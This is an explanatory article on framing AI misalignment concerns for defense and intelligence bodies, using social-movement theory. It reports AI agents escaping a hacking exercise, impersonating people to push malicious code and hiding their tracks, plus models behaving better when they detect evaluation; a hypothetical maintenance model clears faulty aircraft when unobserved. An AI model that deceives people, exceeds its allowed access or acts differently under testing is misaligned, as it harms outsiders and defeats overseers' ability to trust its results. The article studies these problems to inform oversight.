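# Frame Bridging and AI Safety Advocacy in Security Institutions

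## What do AI safety advocates want security institutions to hear?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Many people in the field worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, with no attacker involved. Since about 2023, some have raised this worry with defense ministries, intelligence agencies and other security bodies. They often describe it in terms those bodies already use: reliability, tamper-resistance, and assurance, meaning structured evidence that a system will behave as required in its intended use.

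Sociologists have studied how movements for other causes link their message to the beliefs and interests of people they want to win over, a process called frame alignment. It takes four forms, ranging from bridging two compatible outlooks to transforming one of them. Sociologists have also studied goal displacement, in which an organization comes to serve a goal other than its original one, often its own survival. Both lines of research are relevant to whether a security body that adopts the language of AI safety also adopts the worry that an AI system may go wrong without an enemy causing it.

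### Misalignment, misuse, theft and sabotage

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body with a security mandate, tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 its staff gave AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code,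 and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and no outsider had hijacked it. AISI had set the goal of solving the exercise, but nobody there intended the agent to deceive strangers to achieve it. The case is weaker as evidence because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with workable instructions behaved the same way in some runs. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that its targets were real.

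Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a hostile purpose, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help making a pathogen. Theft means that someone, perhaps a foreign intelligence service, copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. An enemy commits sabotage by corrupting the training data so that the model fails at a chosen moment. Each has a culprit whom an investigator could in principle identify, but AISI's investigators had only a model, a task and their own test conditions to examine.

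Governments accepted the distinction between misuse and misalignment early. The Bletchley declaration of 2023 refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026. The same briefing treats misalignment as one route to a wider danger, loss of control. People can also lose control of AI passively, by trusting automated decisions too much or by automating faster than they can supervise to keep up with competitors. A designer may also build a system to resist control. Misalignment is therefore narrower than loss of control, and an institution can worry a good deal about loss of control while doing little about misalignment.

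### The advocates and their audiences

Some AI safety advocates are researchers who sign public statements or write essays, while others work for policy institutes and campaigns. Their demands differ widely, and the House of Lords Library lists several. ControlAI, a nonprofit backed by more than 100 British parliamentarians, wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wants autonomous AI kept out of critical infrastructure and an off switch that countries would hold jointly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, asks for mandatory testing before release and for regulators with the power to intervene. RAND, an American research organization, studied loss of control for a report commissioned by the British government. Its recommendations resemble emergency planning for a flood or a cyberattack: agreed criteria for detecting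 an incident, protocols for escalation and plans for containment.

A third group works inside government. AISI has a control team, which designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, and an alignment team, which funds research on making systems follow human intentions. Not all members of these teams would call themselves advocates, but they can raise the concern inside an institution without having to lobby it from outside.

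A host institution here is an organization whose attention the advocates seek and whose vocabulary they adopt. Hosts include defense ministries, intelligence agencies such as Britain's MI5 (domestic) and MI6 (foreign), and government AI institutes with security mandates. AISI is a host, and its staff are also a source of the message.

Most of these bodies look for an adversary first, and their experience gives them good reason to. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defense institute RUSI, summarizes a lecture by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He said that his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The agency believes that about 75% of them had links to states. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), which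 summarizes the annual speech by MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, lists Russia and Iran first. On AI, McCallum discussed attackers who use it to improve their reconnaissance and terrorists who might develop bioweapons before he turned to AI as a risk in itself.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) codes the themes of twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. Across these texts, passages about regulation overlapped with passages about risk 66 times and with passages about an adversary once. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Militarization made up 10.67% of its coded passages and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%.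 The sample is small, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that most of the adversary-centered documents date from the first Trump administration, so politics may explain part of what looks like institutional habit.

A danger without an adversary fits security institutions badly because so many of their tools act on people. McCallum credited the expulsion of 1,000 Russian officials from embassies with reducing Russia's capabilities, but when the danger comes from a training process, there is nobody to expel. Analysts cannot recruit a source close to a model's intentions, and a threat of retaliation has no obvious effect on a system that nobody is directing. The subject also causes some embarrassment. When McCallum first raised autonomous AI in his annual speech, in October 2025, he said that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", though it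 would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

Still, these audiences have shown some awareness of the concern. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported that MI5 is launching an AI Threat Assessment Centre. *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (ABC News, 2026) reported that on December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, warned of rogue actors who might use AI to develop weapons. She then called for mechanisms to keep AI from growing beyond people's ability to oversee or control it, a risk that does not require a malicious actor.

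### Frames and securitization

A frame is a shared way of interpreting events, through which people agree on what is wrong, who or what causes it and what to do. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews how scholars have applied it to movements and describes three tasks activists perform when they build a frame.

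Advocates must first name the problem and its cause, which the literature calls diagnostic framing. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about its cause. American peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war but quarreled bitterly over whether to blame runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, moral decline or one of the superpowers. AI safety advocates attribute misalignment to current training and testing methods, which do not reliably produce systems that do what their makers intend.

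The second task, prognostic framing, proposes a remedy. For AI safety, this might be better training methods, tests for deceptive behavior, limits on what an agent can do unsupervised, or a halt to building the most capable systems. Finally, motivational framing gives people a reason to act. Benford found that disarmament activists appealed to the severity of the threat, its urgency, the chance of success and moral duty. The more severe and urgent they made the danger sound, however, the less they felt able to do anything about it. Advocates who speak of human extinction to an official with a two-year budget may face the same problem.

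Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. It succeeds when the audience accepts that presentation, whether or not the threat is real.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two kinds of security language: a logic of threat, with an identified enemy and urgent measures, and a logic of risk, in which officials manage diffuse dangers through precaution and regulation. Misalignment fits the logic of risk better, but their evidence suggests that defense bodies lean toward the logic of threat.

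### Why advocates turned to security language

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories were asking governments to treat AI as a matter of human survival, and they named no enemy. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which added an adversary by casting the United States as the defender of the "free world" against rivals such as China.

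The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* in 2025, in the same week that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI). The paper gives two reasons for the wider shift from safety to security. Policymakers increasingly saw technology as a form of national power, and the label "AI safety" had become a liability because some people thought it covered emotional harm, a partisan subject in the United States. The group was uneasy about the change. It feared that officials would attend only to harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe.

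Feasibility probably also mattered. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government can usually mobilize its own security apparatus more easily than it can launch a multilateral effort. They point to biological weapons: states first dismantled their programs out of national self-interest and only later negotiated a convention against them. They also warn that a national security approach can feed a race in which states take less care. Legislation was also slow in Britain. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but by January 2026 the government had not published a bill. Security bodies already had staff, budgets and ministers' attention. It is hard to tell from what particular advocates published how much each of these reasons influenced them.

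### The survival test

Benford and Snow report that the cause a movement names tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable. They say some studies support this, but they treat the matter as open. If this holds, an institution that replaces the cause that advocates name with another will probably end up with different remedies, even if it keeps the advocates' vocabulary.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows how much the choice of remedy can depend on the diagnosis. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, and called them closer to operational failures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) again pointed to a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. The remedy for that problem is to isolate the tests. By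 September, Anthropic's researchers had re-run the models from edited versions of the transcripts and studied their internal activity, and the company also found misalignment. The models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task despite the harm it could do. Fixing this requires changes to training and new tests of the models' conduct. Anthropic is pursuing both remedies, but it believes that isolation alone would have prevented the incidents, so an institution could fix the network and leave the misalignment unaddressed.

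Even people who accept the second diagnosis can differ over the details. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated. More training may help if training explains the improvement, but if the models recognized the test, their good behavior is weak evidence of how they will act elsewhere.

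This reference therefore uses a yardstick of its own, the survival test, to judge whether a concern has lasted inside a host institution. It has three checks:

1. Does the institution still name the original cause, here misalignment?
2. Does it accept a remedy aimed at that cause?
3. Does it give someone the means and authority to apply that remedy?

The first two checks follow from the distinction between diagnosis and remedy, since an official may mention misalignment in a speech and then fund only defenses against foreign hackers. The third goes beyond framing, which concerns what people believe and say, because a remedy changes very little without money, access to the models or the power to stop a deployment.

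In borderline cases, a remedy counts for the second check if it would still have a purpose in a world without hostile people. Retraining a reckless model counts. AISI's plan to monitor agents during a test and block them when they leave the test's scope also counts, because AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. Guarding model weights against foreign spies does not count, because it would lose most of its purpose in such a world.

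A measure can fail the survival test and still do good. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that if Washington made AI companies protect their model weights from China, it might also keep dangerous models from other malicious groups and make it less likely that AI progress speeds up uncontrollably. The measure would still fail the test because it would not require anyone to find out how the protected models behave, which was the original concern.

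## Is adopting security vocabulary frame bridging or something else?

When AI safety advocates talk to a defense ministry about assurance and tamper-resistance, they are frame bridging only if the ministry already sees the issue in a compatible way. The sociologists Benford and Snow reserve the term for frames that are "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected", which lack only an organizational link. Some of what advocates tell security bodies meets this condition. Their central claim, that an AI system can be dangerous with no enemy behind it, mostly does not, because it conflicts with what much of the audience assumes about where threats come from.

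### Four kinds of frame alignment

The theory comes from *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements. Snow and colleagues wanted to connect two accounts of why people take part in movements. Social psychologists looked at what participants thought and felt, while the rival resource mobilization school looked at organization and politics. Snow and colleagues proposed that people take part when their interests, values and beliefs fit an organization's activities and goals, and that activists and recruits have to keep working to maintain that fit. They called some form of this alignment necessary for participation.

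The concept of frame bridging comes from work on why people join movements, and an official who starts using the word "assurance" has not joined one. But Benford and Snow also apply the concept to people who might provide a movement with resources. A security body with a budget and legal powers could provide these, so the theory applies to it, though less directly than to a recruit.

Bridging is probably among the most common of the four processes, although Benford and Snow say that few researchers have studied it systematically. In the late 1980s, West German activists campaigning against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their frame with those of peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups. In *Mesomobilization Contexts*, Gerhards and Rucht analyzed leaflets from two West German campaigns. In each they found a master frame, a broad interpretation that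 many groups with quite different concerns could share, which let them protest together. One master frame concerned imperialism and the other hegemonic power.

In frame amplification, activists stress or clarify a value that people already hold. Benford and Snow think this matters most for stigmatized movements. Their example is white separatists in the United States, who adopted the respectable language of "love," "pride" and "heritage preservation" to shed the stigma of white supremacy while remaining separatists.

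Frame extension widens a movement's message to include issues that activists presume matter to the audience, but it can go too far. *The Role of Ideas*, a teaching chapter on social movements, recounts how organizers in California drafted a ballot measure that called for freezing nuclear weapons and spending the money on human needs instead. When polls showed that the measure would fail, they removed the spending demand, and it passed. One ballot can't show that the cut made the difference, but Benford and Snow report that extension has caused disputes within other movements about ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

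Frame transformation is the most demanding of the four, since activists have to change how people understand something. The sociologist White studied, as a participant, a Black feminist collective that set out to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape. It offered a different account of the causes of sexual assault, backed by FBI statistics and social science research. Benford and Snow found few other studies that deal explicitly with transformation.

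### Sorting the advocates' messages

The useful question to ask of any message is what the listener must already believe for it to work.

Guarding model weights is the clearest candidate for bridging. A counterintelligence officer and an AI safety researcher both want to stop a foreign service from copying a model, the researcher perhaps because a thief might strip out the model's safeguards or run it without supervision. Neither has to change their mind, so an introduction and a joint project may be enough. Preventing misuse is similar, because an agency that tracks terrorists already believes that they will look for better weapons.

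Frame bridging also requires that the two frames be structurally unconnected, which may not hold at AISI. The institute already has safety researchers on its staff, so one who briefs colleagues on stolen model weights is using an existing link. The term therefore fits the first contact better than the routine work that follows. The joint project may also succeed without anyone mentioning misalignment, because theft and misuse both involve a human culprit.

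Advocates who stress command and human control are using frame amplification. Armed forces already believe that subordinates and weapons should do what commanders order, and an AI agent that pursues its own aims conflicts with that belief, regardless of who built it. The head of MI6 appealed to a similar value when she called for human oversight of AI. Among messages that don't try to change the audience's outlook, this one is closest to the advocates' original worry.

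The term "loss of control" doesn't specify a cause. Commanders can lose control because an enemy jams a radio link, an operator misreads a screen, or staff delegate too much. An officer who agrees that humans must stay in charge may therefore decide that a person should approve every action. That rule is sensible, but it does little good if the person relies on the model's own account of what it is doing.

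Adding export controls or rivalry with China to the case for AI safety is frame extension, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the "free world" and its competitors. Benford and Snow report that Gerhards and Rucht suggested a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, provided activists can connect the problems plausibly. Advocates can argue that a country with a secure lead has time to make its systems safe. But an official who accepts the rivalry can conclude that a country in a race has no time to wait for better tests, in which case the extension undermines the safety concern it was supposed to help.

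The claim that a system can be dangerous with no enemy behind it calls for frame transformation when the audience assumes that somebody intends the harm, because accepting the claim means changing that diagnosis. The size of the change depends on the audience. An intelligence agency would have to change its diagnosis more than an air force's accident investigators, who already look into crashes without assuming sabotage. For the investigators, the claim may need little more than amplification.

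Misalignment is hard to classify even for the accident investigators. An agent in AISI's hacking exercise covered its tracks, which a broken part does not do. That resembles an adversary's behavior, but no adversary directed it. Staff who sort events into accidents and attacks have no obvious category for it, and they may choose whichever one their office handles.

Frame theory is least helpful to an advocate who wants an intelligence agency to revise its idea of a threat. *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* (Oliver and Johnston, 2000) observes that bridging, amplification and extension all take the audience's beliefs largely as given. Only transformation changes those beliefs. The 1986 article drew its examples of transformation from religious movements, in which converts reinterpreted their own lives, and it described what such a change feels like more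 than how activists bring it about.

None of the four processes covers cases where activists deliberately shrink a frame by leaving parts of it out. Lavine, Cobb and Roussin (2017), in *When Saying Less Is Something New*, call this frame contraction and distinguish removal, minimization and restriction. They study the United Auto Workers, an American union, in its bargaining with carmakers in 1945–46 and 1949–50.

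Contraction describes much of the use of security vocabulary better than bridging does. An advocate who talks about "reliability" but doesn't mention that models may have unintended aims is presenting a smaller frame rather than linking two complete ones, and the listener may not know that anything is missing. Leaving this out can be prudent. MI5's director general felt the need to disown "Hollywood movie scenarios" before he raised autonomous AI, and a first meeting may go better without such scenarios. The omission becomes a problem if nobody corrects it at the second meeting.

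### One failure in several vocabularies

In a hypothetical case, an air force buys an AI model to read maintenance records and decide which aircraft are fit to fly. During training, the developer rewarded the model both for agreeing with human inspectors and for keeping aircraft available. The model grounds faulty aircraft in trials, where inspectors recheck every decision, but begins to clear aircraft with marginal faults in service, where they recheck very few. Nobody has altered the model, and the developer never wanted it to behave this way. It has learned to keep aircraft flying and to report faults when inspectors are likely to check.

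| Description | Cause to look for | Remedy to propose |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Training that left the model with an aim nobody intended | Retraining, trials that the model cannot tell from service, limits on what it decides alone |
| Reliability | Chance errors, or conditions in service that differ from the trials | More trials, cleaner records, a second system as a check |
| Assurance | Too little evidence that the trials predict conduct in service | A structured safety argument, independent review, monitoring in service |
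| Tamper-resistance | An intruder or supplier who altered the model or its training data | Access controls, vetting of suppliers, a digital signature on the approved model |

The security officer's remedy, a digital signature, is the easiest to assess. It shows whether the installed model is the one the developer shipped. Here the signature would match, because the model already had the fault when the developer shipped it. The officer could correctly find that nobody had tampered with the model and close the inquiry, leaving the faulty model to continue clearing aircraft.

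A reliability engineer would get closer, since they would at least notice that the model misses more faults in service than it did on trial. But a standard remedy, adding a backup, assumes that the two systems err independently, and that assumption fails here. If two independent systems each miss one fault in 100, both will miss the same fault only once in 10,000. A second copy of the same model, with the same training and information, will tend to clear the same aircraft for the same reason, so the pair will still miss about one fault in 100.

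When advocates use the term "assurance", how much of their original concern survives depends on who writes the requirement. Assurance specialists ask what evidence supports a claim, and here the claim that the model is safe rests on the premise that it behaves the same way in trials and in service. If the air force makes the developer defend that premise, and names a model that acts differently under observation as one of the ways it could be false, most of the concern survives. If the air force asks only for test results, the developer can supply excellent ones even if the premise is false. Of the terms in the table, "assurance" therefore gives advocates the most room to preserve their concern, but they have to supply the content of the requirement themselves.

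### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Reliability appeals to officials because it can be measured. Suppose testers give the model 3,000 records of faulty aircraft and it grounds every one. If its true rate of wrong clearances were 0.1%, the chance of grounding all 3,000 would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

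The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 records are 30 scenarios with the dates and serial numbers changed, and the model either handles a scenario properly every time or never does. The testers then have 30 pieces of evidence, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%.

It also requires the trials to resemble real use, and misalignment undermines this condition. A model might wrongly clear 5% of faulty aircraft when it classifies a decision as real, and none when it detects a trial. If it detects every trial, it will pass all 3,000, and would pass three million. In service, it would then wrongly clear about 500 of 10,000 faulty aircraft, when the testers expected at most 10.

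In this example, a model that recognizes every trial will never fail one, however many are run. Partial recognition is more realistic and nearly as troublesome. If the model mistakes one trial in 100 for real service and fails 5% of those, its chance of failing any given trial is 0.05%, and it will get through all 3,000 without a failure about 22% of the time. If the testers can make one trial in ten pass for real service, the chance of seeing no failures drops below one in a million.

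Reliability engineers know that a test should resemble real use, but they usually expect differences between the two to come from heat, dust, bad data or careless operators, all of which they can measure and reproduce. They have less reason to expect the system itself to respond to signs that it is being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such a response explains the better behavior of some newer models. An engineer who has heard the concern described only as "reliability" would have no particular reason to consider that explanation.

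### How much of frame theory to rely on

Benford, one of the founders of framing theory, is also one of its sharpest critics. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997), he conceded that researchers had not shown that frames affect mobilization at all. They had hardly studied framings that failed, and tended to start from a successful movement, look back at what its activists had said, and assume that their words had caused the success.

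The same mistake is possible with AI. If advocates start to say "assurance" and a ministry then funds assurance, the new word seems to be the reason, but the ministry may have planned the spending anyway. A fair test would need cases in which advocates used security language and failed, as well as cases in which they spoke bluntly about misalignment and succeeded.

Benford also complained that his colleagues had compiled a very long list of named frames without explaining much about how people make or change them. They wrote as if movements could speak, when only people can, and as if those people had no emotions. They also paid too much attention to leaders, as though the right words were enough to mobilize people. A study of security institutions could easily repeat this last error by collecting directors' speeches and ignoring the engineers and procurement officers who decide what to test.

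Three years later, Benford and Snow had somewhat better evidence. They single out one systematic study, by Cress and Snow, of 15 organizations of homeless people in eight American cities. It identified six combinations of conditions that led to some kind of success. A robust account of the problem, the solution or both appeared most often, and no other condition appeared in more than three combinations. In *The Role of Ideas*, an organization that named "homelessness" as the problem and blamed "the government" had an inarticulate frame, while one that named shelter conditions and called on service providers to correct them had an articulate one. Benford and Snow say that a single study hardly settles the matter, but it gives AI safety advocates at least a reason to worry about vague words, since "make AI reliable" is closer to the first organization's frame than to the second's.

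Oliver and Johnston raise a more fundamental objection, that scholars use "frame" as a synonym for ideology, which they define as a system of ideas that combines a theory of society with values and norms about what to do. Their best example is the American conflict over abortion, in which both sides adopted the language of civil rights, one for the fetus and the other for the woman, while holding opposite beliefs. Shared vocabulary is therefore poor evidence of shared belief. An official and an AI safety researcher may both call for "trustworthy AI", but the official may mean a system that no foreign intelligence service has tampered with, while the researcher means one whose aims its makers understand.

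They also doubt that framing can do much. People learn an ideology slowly, through education and repeated contact, and a good frame may at best begin that process. If this is right, a well-chosen phrase may get an advocate a hearing, but changing how an intelligence agency thinks about threats will take something closer to teaching.

Snow and Benford (2000), in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, accepted that they had glossed over how framing relates to ideology. They agreed that scholars need both concepts and denied ever having wanted to drop ideology. They thought their critics had mistaken framing for something inside people's heads, when it consists largely of argument between people, which researchers can observe. In their view, activists build frames from existing ideologies, which also limit the frames they can build.

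According to this reply, when events contradict a group's beliefs, its members often reinterpret one or the other until the two fit again. An incident like AISI's may therefore teach a security institution less than advocates hope. Its staff could conclude that capable models sometimes behave badly on their own, or that someone set up the test wrongly. The second explanation may be partly true, and it lets the staff keep their existing beliefs.

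The four processes, with contraction added, are useful labels for what a speaker asks of a particular audience, but they do not show whether the request succeeded. To find that out, a researcher has to look at what the institution does afterward, including cases where it does nothing. Resonance, the literature's term for whether an audience finds a frame credible and important, is a separate question.

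### Why the remedy should follow the translated cause

Benford and Snow cite three studies for a link between how a movement diagnoses a problem and the remedy it proposes. All three concern movements' own frames, and none examines a concern after a host institution has restated it. Applying the finding to defense ministries is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one, since an official who must justify spending has to say what problem the money will solve.

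Even within a movement, the link between diagnosis and remedy is loose, and a diagnosis rules out some remedies more reliably than it determines which one members choose. American opponents of the death penalty shared a cause, but one wing sought abolition while a wing of litigators tried to save their clients one at a time. In another study, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

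Institutions also help translate the ideas that advocates bring them. Benford and Snow, writing about how ideas spread between cultures, distinguish strategic fitting, in which the promoter tailors an idea to the host, from strategic selection, in which the adopter chooses what to borrow and adapts it. Even if an advocate tailors the message to a ministry, the ministry can select only the part about foreign spies. Scholars of co-optation study what institutions do with an idea once they have it, including accepting it without making the change its supporters wanted.

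With those reservations, the theory predicts where institutions will direct money and authority, which can be checked against the record. If an institution treats the concern as tamper-resistance, most of both should go to controlling access and vetting suppliers and staff. If it treats the concern as reliability, they should go to more trials and to backups. If it treats the concern as assurance, they should go to evidence and review, which should cover misalignment only if a written requirement says so. The prediction fails if institutions that talk only about tampering or reliability also pay for changes to training, or for tests of how a model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

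## When does a security audience accept a reframed concern?

Before a ministry can fund a remedy, someone in it has to find the concern believable and worth their time. Sociologists call a frame with both qualities "resonant." According to Benford and Snow, a frame's credibility depends on its consistency, evidence the audience can recognize, and the speaker's standing. Its salience, or felt importance, depends on how much the matter means to the audience and how well it fits their experience and the stories they know. Most of this is still hypothesis. Benford and Snow qualify each prediction with the word "hypothetically," and they found little research on consistency.

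### Half an hour with a defense official

Suppose an advocate meets a defense official who will decide whether AI agents may run a supply network. The advocate claims that an agent can pass every test and still pursue a goal nobody gave it.

Consistency means that a speaker's claims agree with each other and with the speaker's actions. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition. Benford and Snow cite research suggesting that this limited its support. The advocate has a similar problem if they say that nobody can verify an agent's aims and then urge the ministry to deploy agents faster than China. An AI company's representative who gives the same warning has a worse problem, because the company is selling the agent.

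To find a claim credible, listeners need to be able to point to something in the world that they read as a sign it is true. AISI's hacking exercise gives the advocate real events to point to. But defense officials normally rely on test reports, and the advocate is telling them to distrust a favorable one. That can sound like a claim no evidence could refute. One answer is to propose a test that could support or undermine the claim, such as disguising some trials as real service and comparing the results with those from undisguised trials.

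Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows how much a recognizable event may matter. In July 2026, Engagious played messages on AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who recorded their reactions on a dial. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked outsiders and acted deceptively. These groups found catastrophic risk plausible, whereas the July groups had treated it as conjecture. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the incident.

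The advocate's standing also matters. Benford found that peace groups in the 1980s enlisted former members of the defense establishment, including Admiral Eugene Carroll, Daniel Ellsberg and John Stockwell, to speak at rallies and press conferences. Their careers made the movement's claims harder to dismiss, but their audiences were the public and the press. A serving officer might have trusted Ellsberg less because he had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A retired head of weapons testing would probably have a better chance of reaching the supply official than someone famous for breaking with the department.

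The official may believe all of this and still give it low priority. Benford and Snow expect people to respond more to a frame that concerns the values they rank highest. A supply officer presumably cares most about whether ammunition arrives, so a warning that the agent may hide shortages to protect its delivery score is more likely to persuade them than a warning about misalignment in general. The specific warning also keeps misalignment as the cause, since the agent would be hiding shortages to serve an aim that nobody intended.

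The role of experience has been tested most directly. *What Strikes the Responsive Chord* (Ketelaars 2016) uses a survey of more than 5,000 participants in 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to compare their reasons for marching with the organizers' frames. Frames that appealed to everyday experience resonated more than abstract or technical ones. Protesters are an easier audience than officials because they have already turned out, but appealing to experience still seems like sound advice. Few officials have encountered software that behaves better under inspection, so an advocate may persuade them more easily by comparing it to a unit repainting its barracks the week before a general's visit, which many of them have seen, than by explaining how AI training works.

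Defense institutions' many stories about surprise attack, sabotage and betrayal all involve an enemy, while the familiar stories about machines that turn on their makers come from films. In August, Engagious used a script acknowledging that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* themselves. Engagious thinks the acknowledgment gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) worry in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such films lead people to associate an AI takeover with supervillains rather than serious policy debate.

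### What experiments on security language have found

An experiment on climate change gives some reason to doubt that security language wins over skeptics. In December 2010, researchers randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three news articles, which described climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article produced the most anger. It especially angered people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, a conservative-leaning group that security language was supposed to reach. One of the two sentences that angered them most cited the Pentagon's defense review.

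The researchers could only guess why. These readers may have felt that someone was using a value they held dear to promote a cause they rejected, or the messenger may not have suited the message. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) examined the second possibility in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*. In July 2018 they showed 1,850 people, recruited online, an appeal that stressed either the environmental or the security risks of climate change, and attributed it to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no source at all.

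People were more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security when an appeal was attributed to military leaders than when the same appeal had no named source. This happened even when the appeal was about the environment, but naming military leaders did not make people more likely to see climate change as a threat to the environment. Participants seem to have assumed that a message from military leaders was about security. If an advocate sends a retired general to explain misalignment to an official, the official may likewise become more worried about national security without learning more about how training can go wrong.

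*A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) tested an ordinary soldier as the messenger instead of a military leader. In May 2019, about 1,700 American adults read either a short opinion piece or, in the control group, a history of baseball. The opinion piece came from a soldier or a climate scientist and concerned the environment or national security. The researchers estimated that 16% of the strongest conservatives in the control group believed that humans cause climate change, compared with 38% of those who read the soldier's piece on national security. The shares who called rising temperatures very or extremely dangerous were 19% and 31%, but this difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

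The soldier changed some participants' minds about the cause of climate change but did not change support for four climate policies. This gives advocates less reason to hope that the right messenger will do both. However, the opinion pieces did not argue for any particular policy, and one that did might have done better. Participants also answered immediately after reading. Motta and colleagues warn that people may forget such messages within days, and that they hear competing ones outside an experiment.

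*The money or the morals* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) used three field surveys and an experiment with written scenarios to study how employees persuade managers to act on social issues. Unlike the earlier participants, these managers had to make decisions on behalf of an organization. The study found that moral language influenced them more than economic language, especially when it appealed to the organization's own values or mission. Earlier research had found that employees think economic language works best. Moral language worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, not because it inspired them.

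Advocates who argue only from reliability and cost may therefore be giving up moral arguments unnecessarily. Armed forces have their own moral vocabulary, much of it about what commanders owe to the people who depend on them. An official might well expect to feel guilty about approving an AI agent without asking how it behaves when nobody is checking. Mayer and colleagues did not study defense ministries, but the managers in their study resemble the supply official more than online survey respondents do.

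### Message tests and polls on AI

Research on messages about AI has grown quickly since 2025, but most of it concerns the public. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They wanted to find out what would bring citizens into politics, which is a different question from what an official will believe.

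The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters that comes closest to comparing safety and security language. When asked about individual proposals, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 59% supported national-security testing by the federal government. More Republicans than Democrats supported the national-security version (65% versus 56%), but 72% of Republicans supported the safety version, so the word "security" brought no visible advantage even among them.

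This is suggestive at best. The two items differ in more than one word, since one makes testing mandatory and the other puts the federal government in charge of it, and some Republicans may have objected to the federal role. The survey also found that 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, but asking people whether they agree with a statement tends to produce high numbers. A clean test would randomly assign people to read the same proposal described as a matter of safety, security or rivalry with China.

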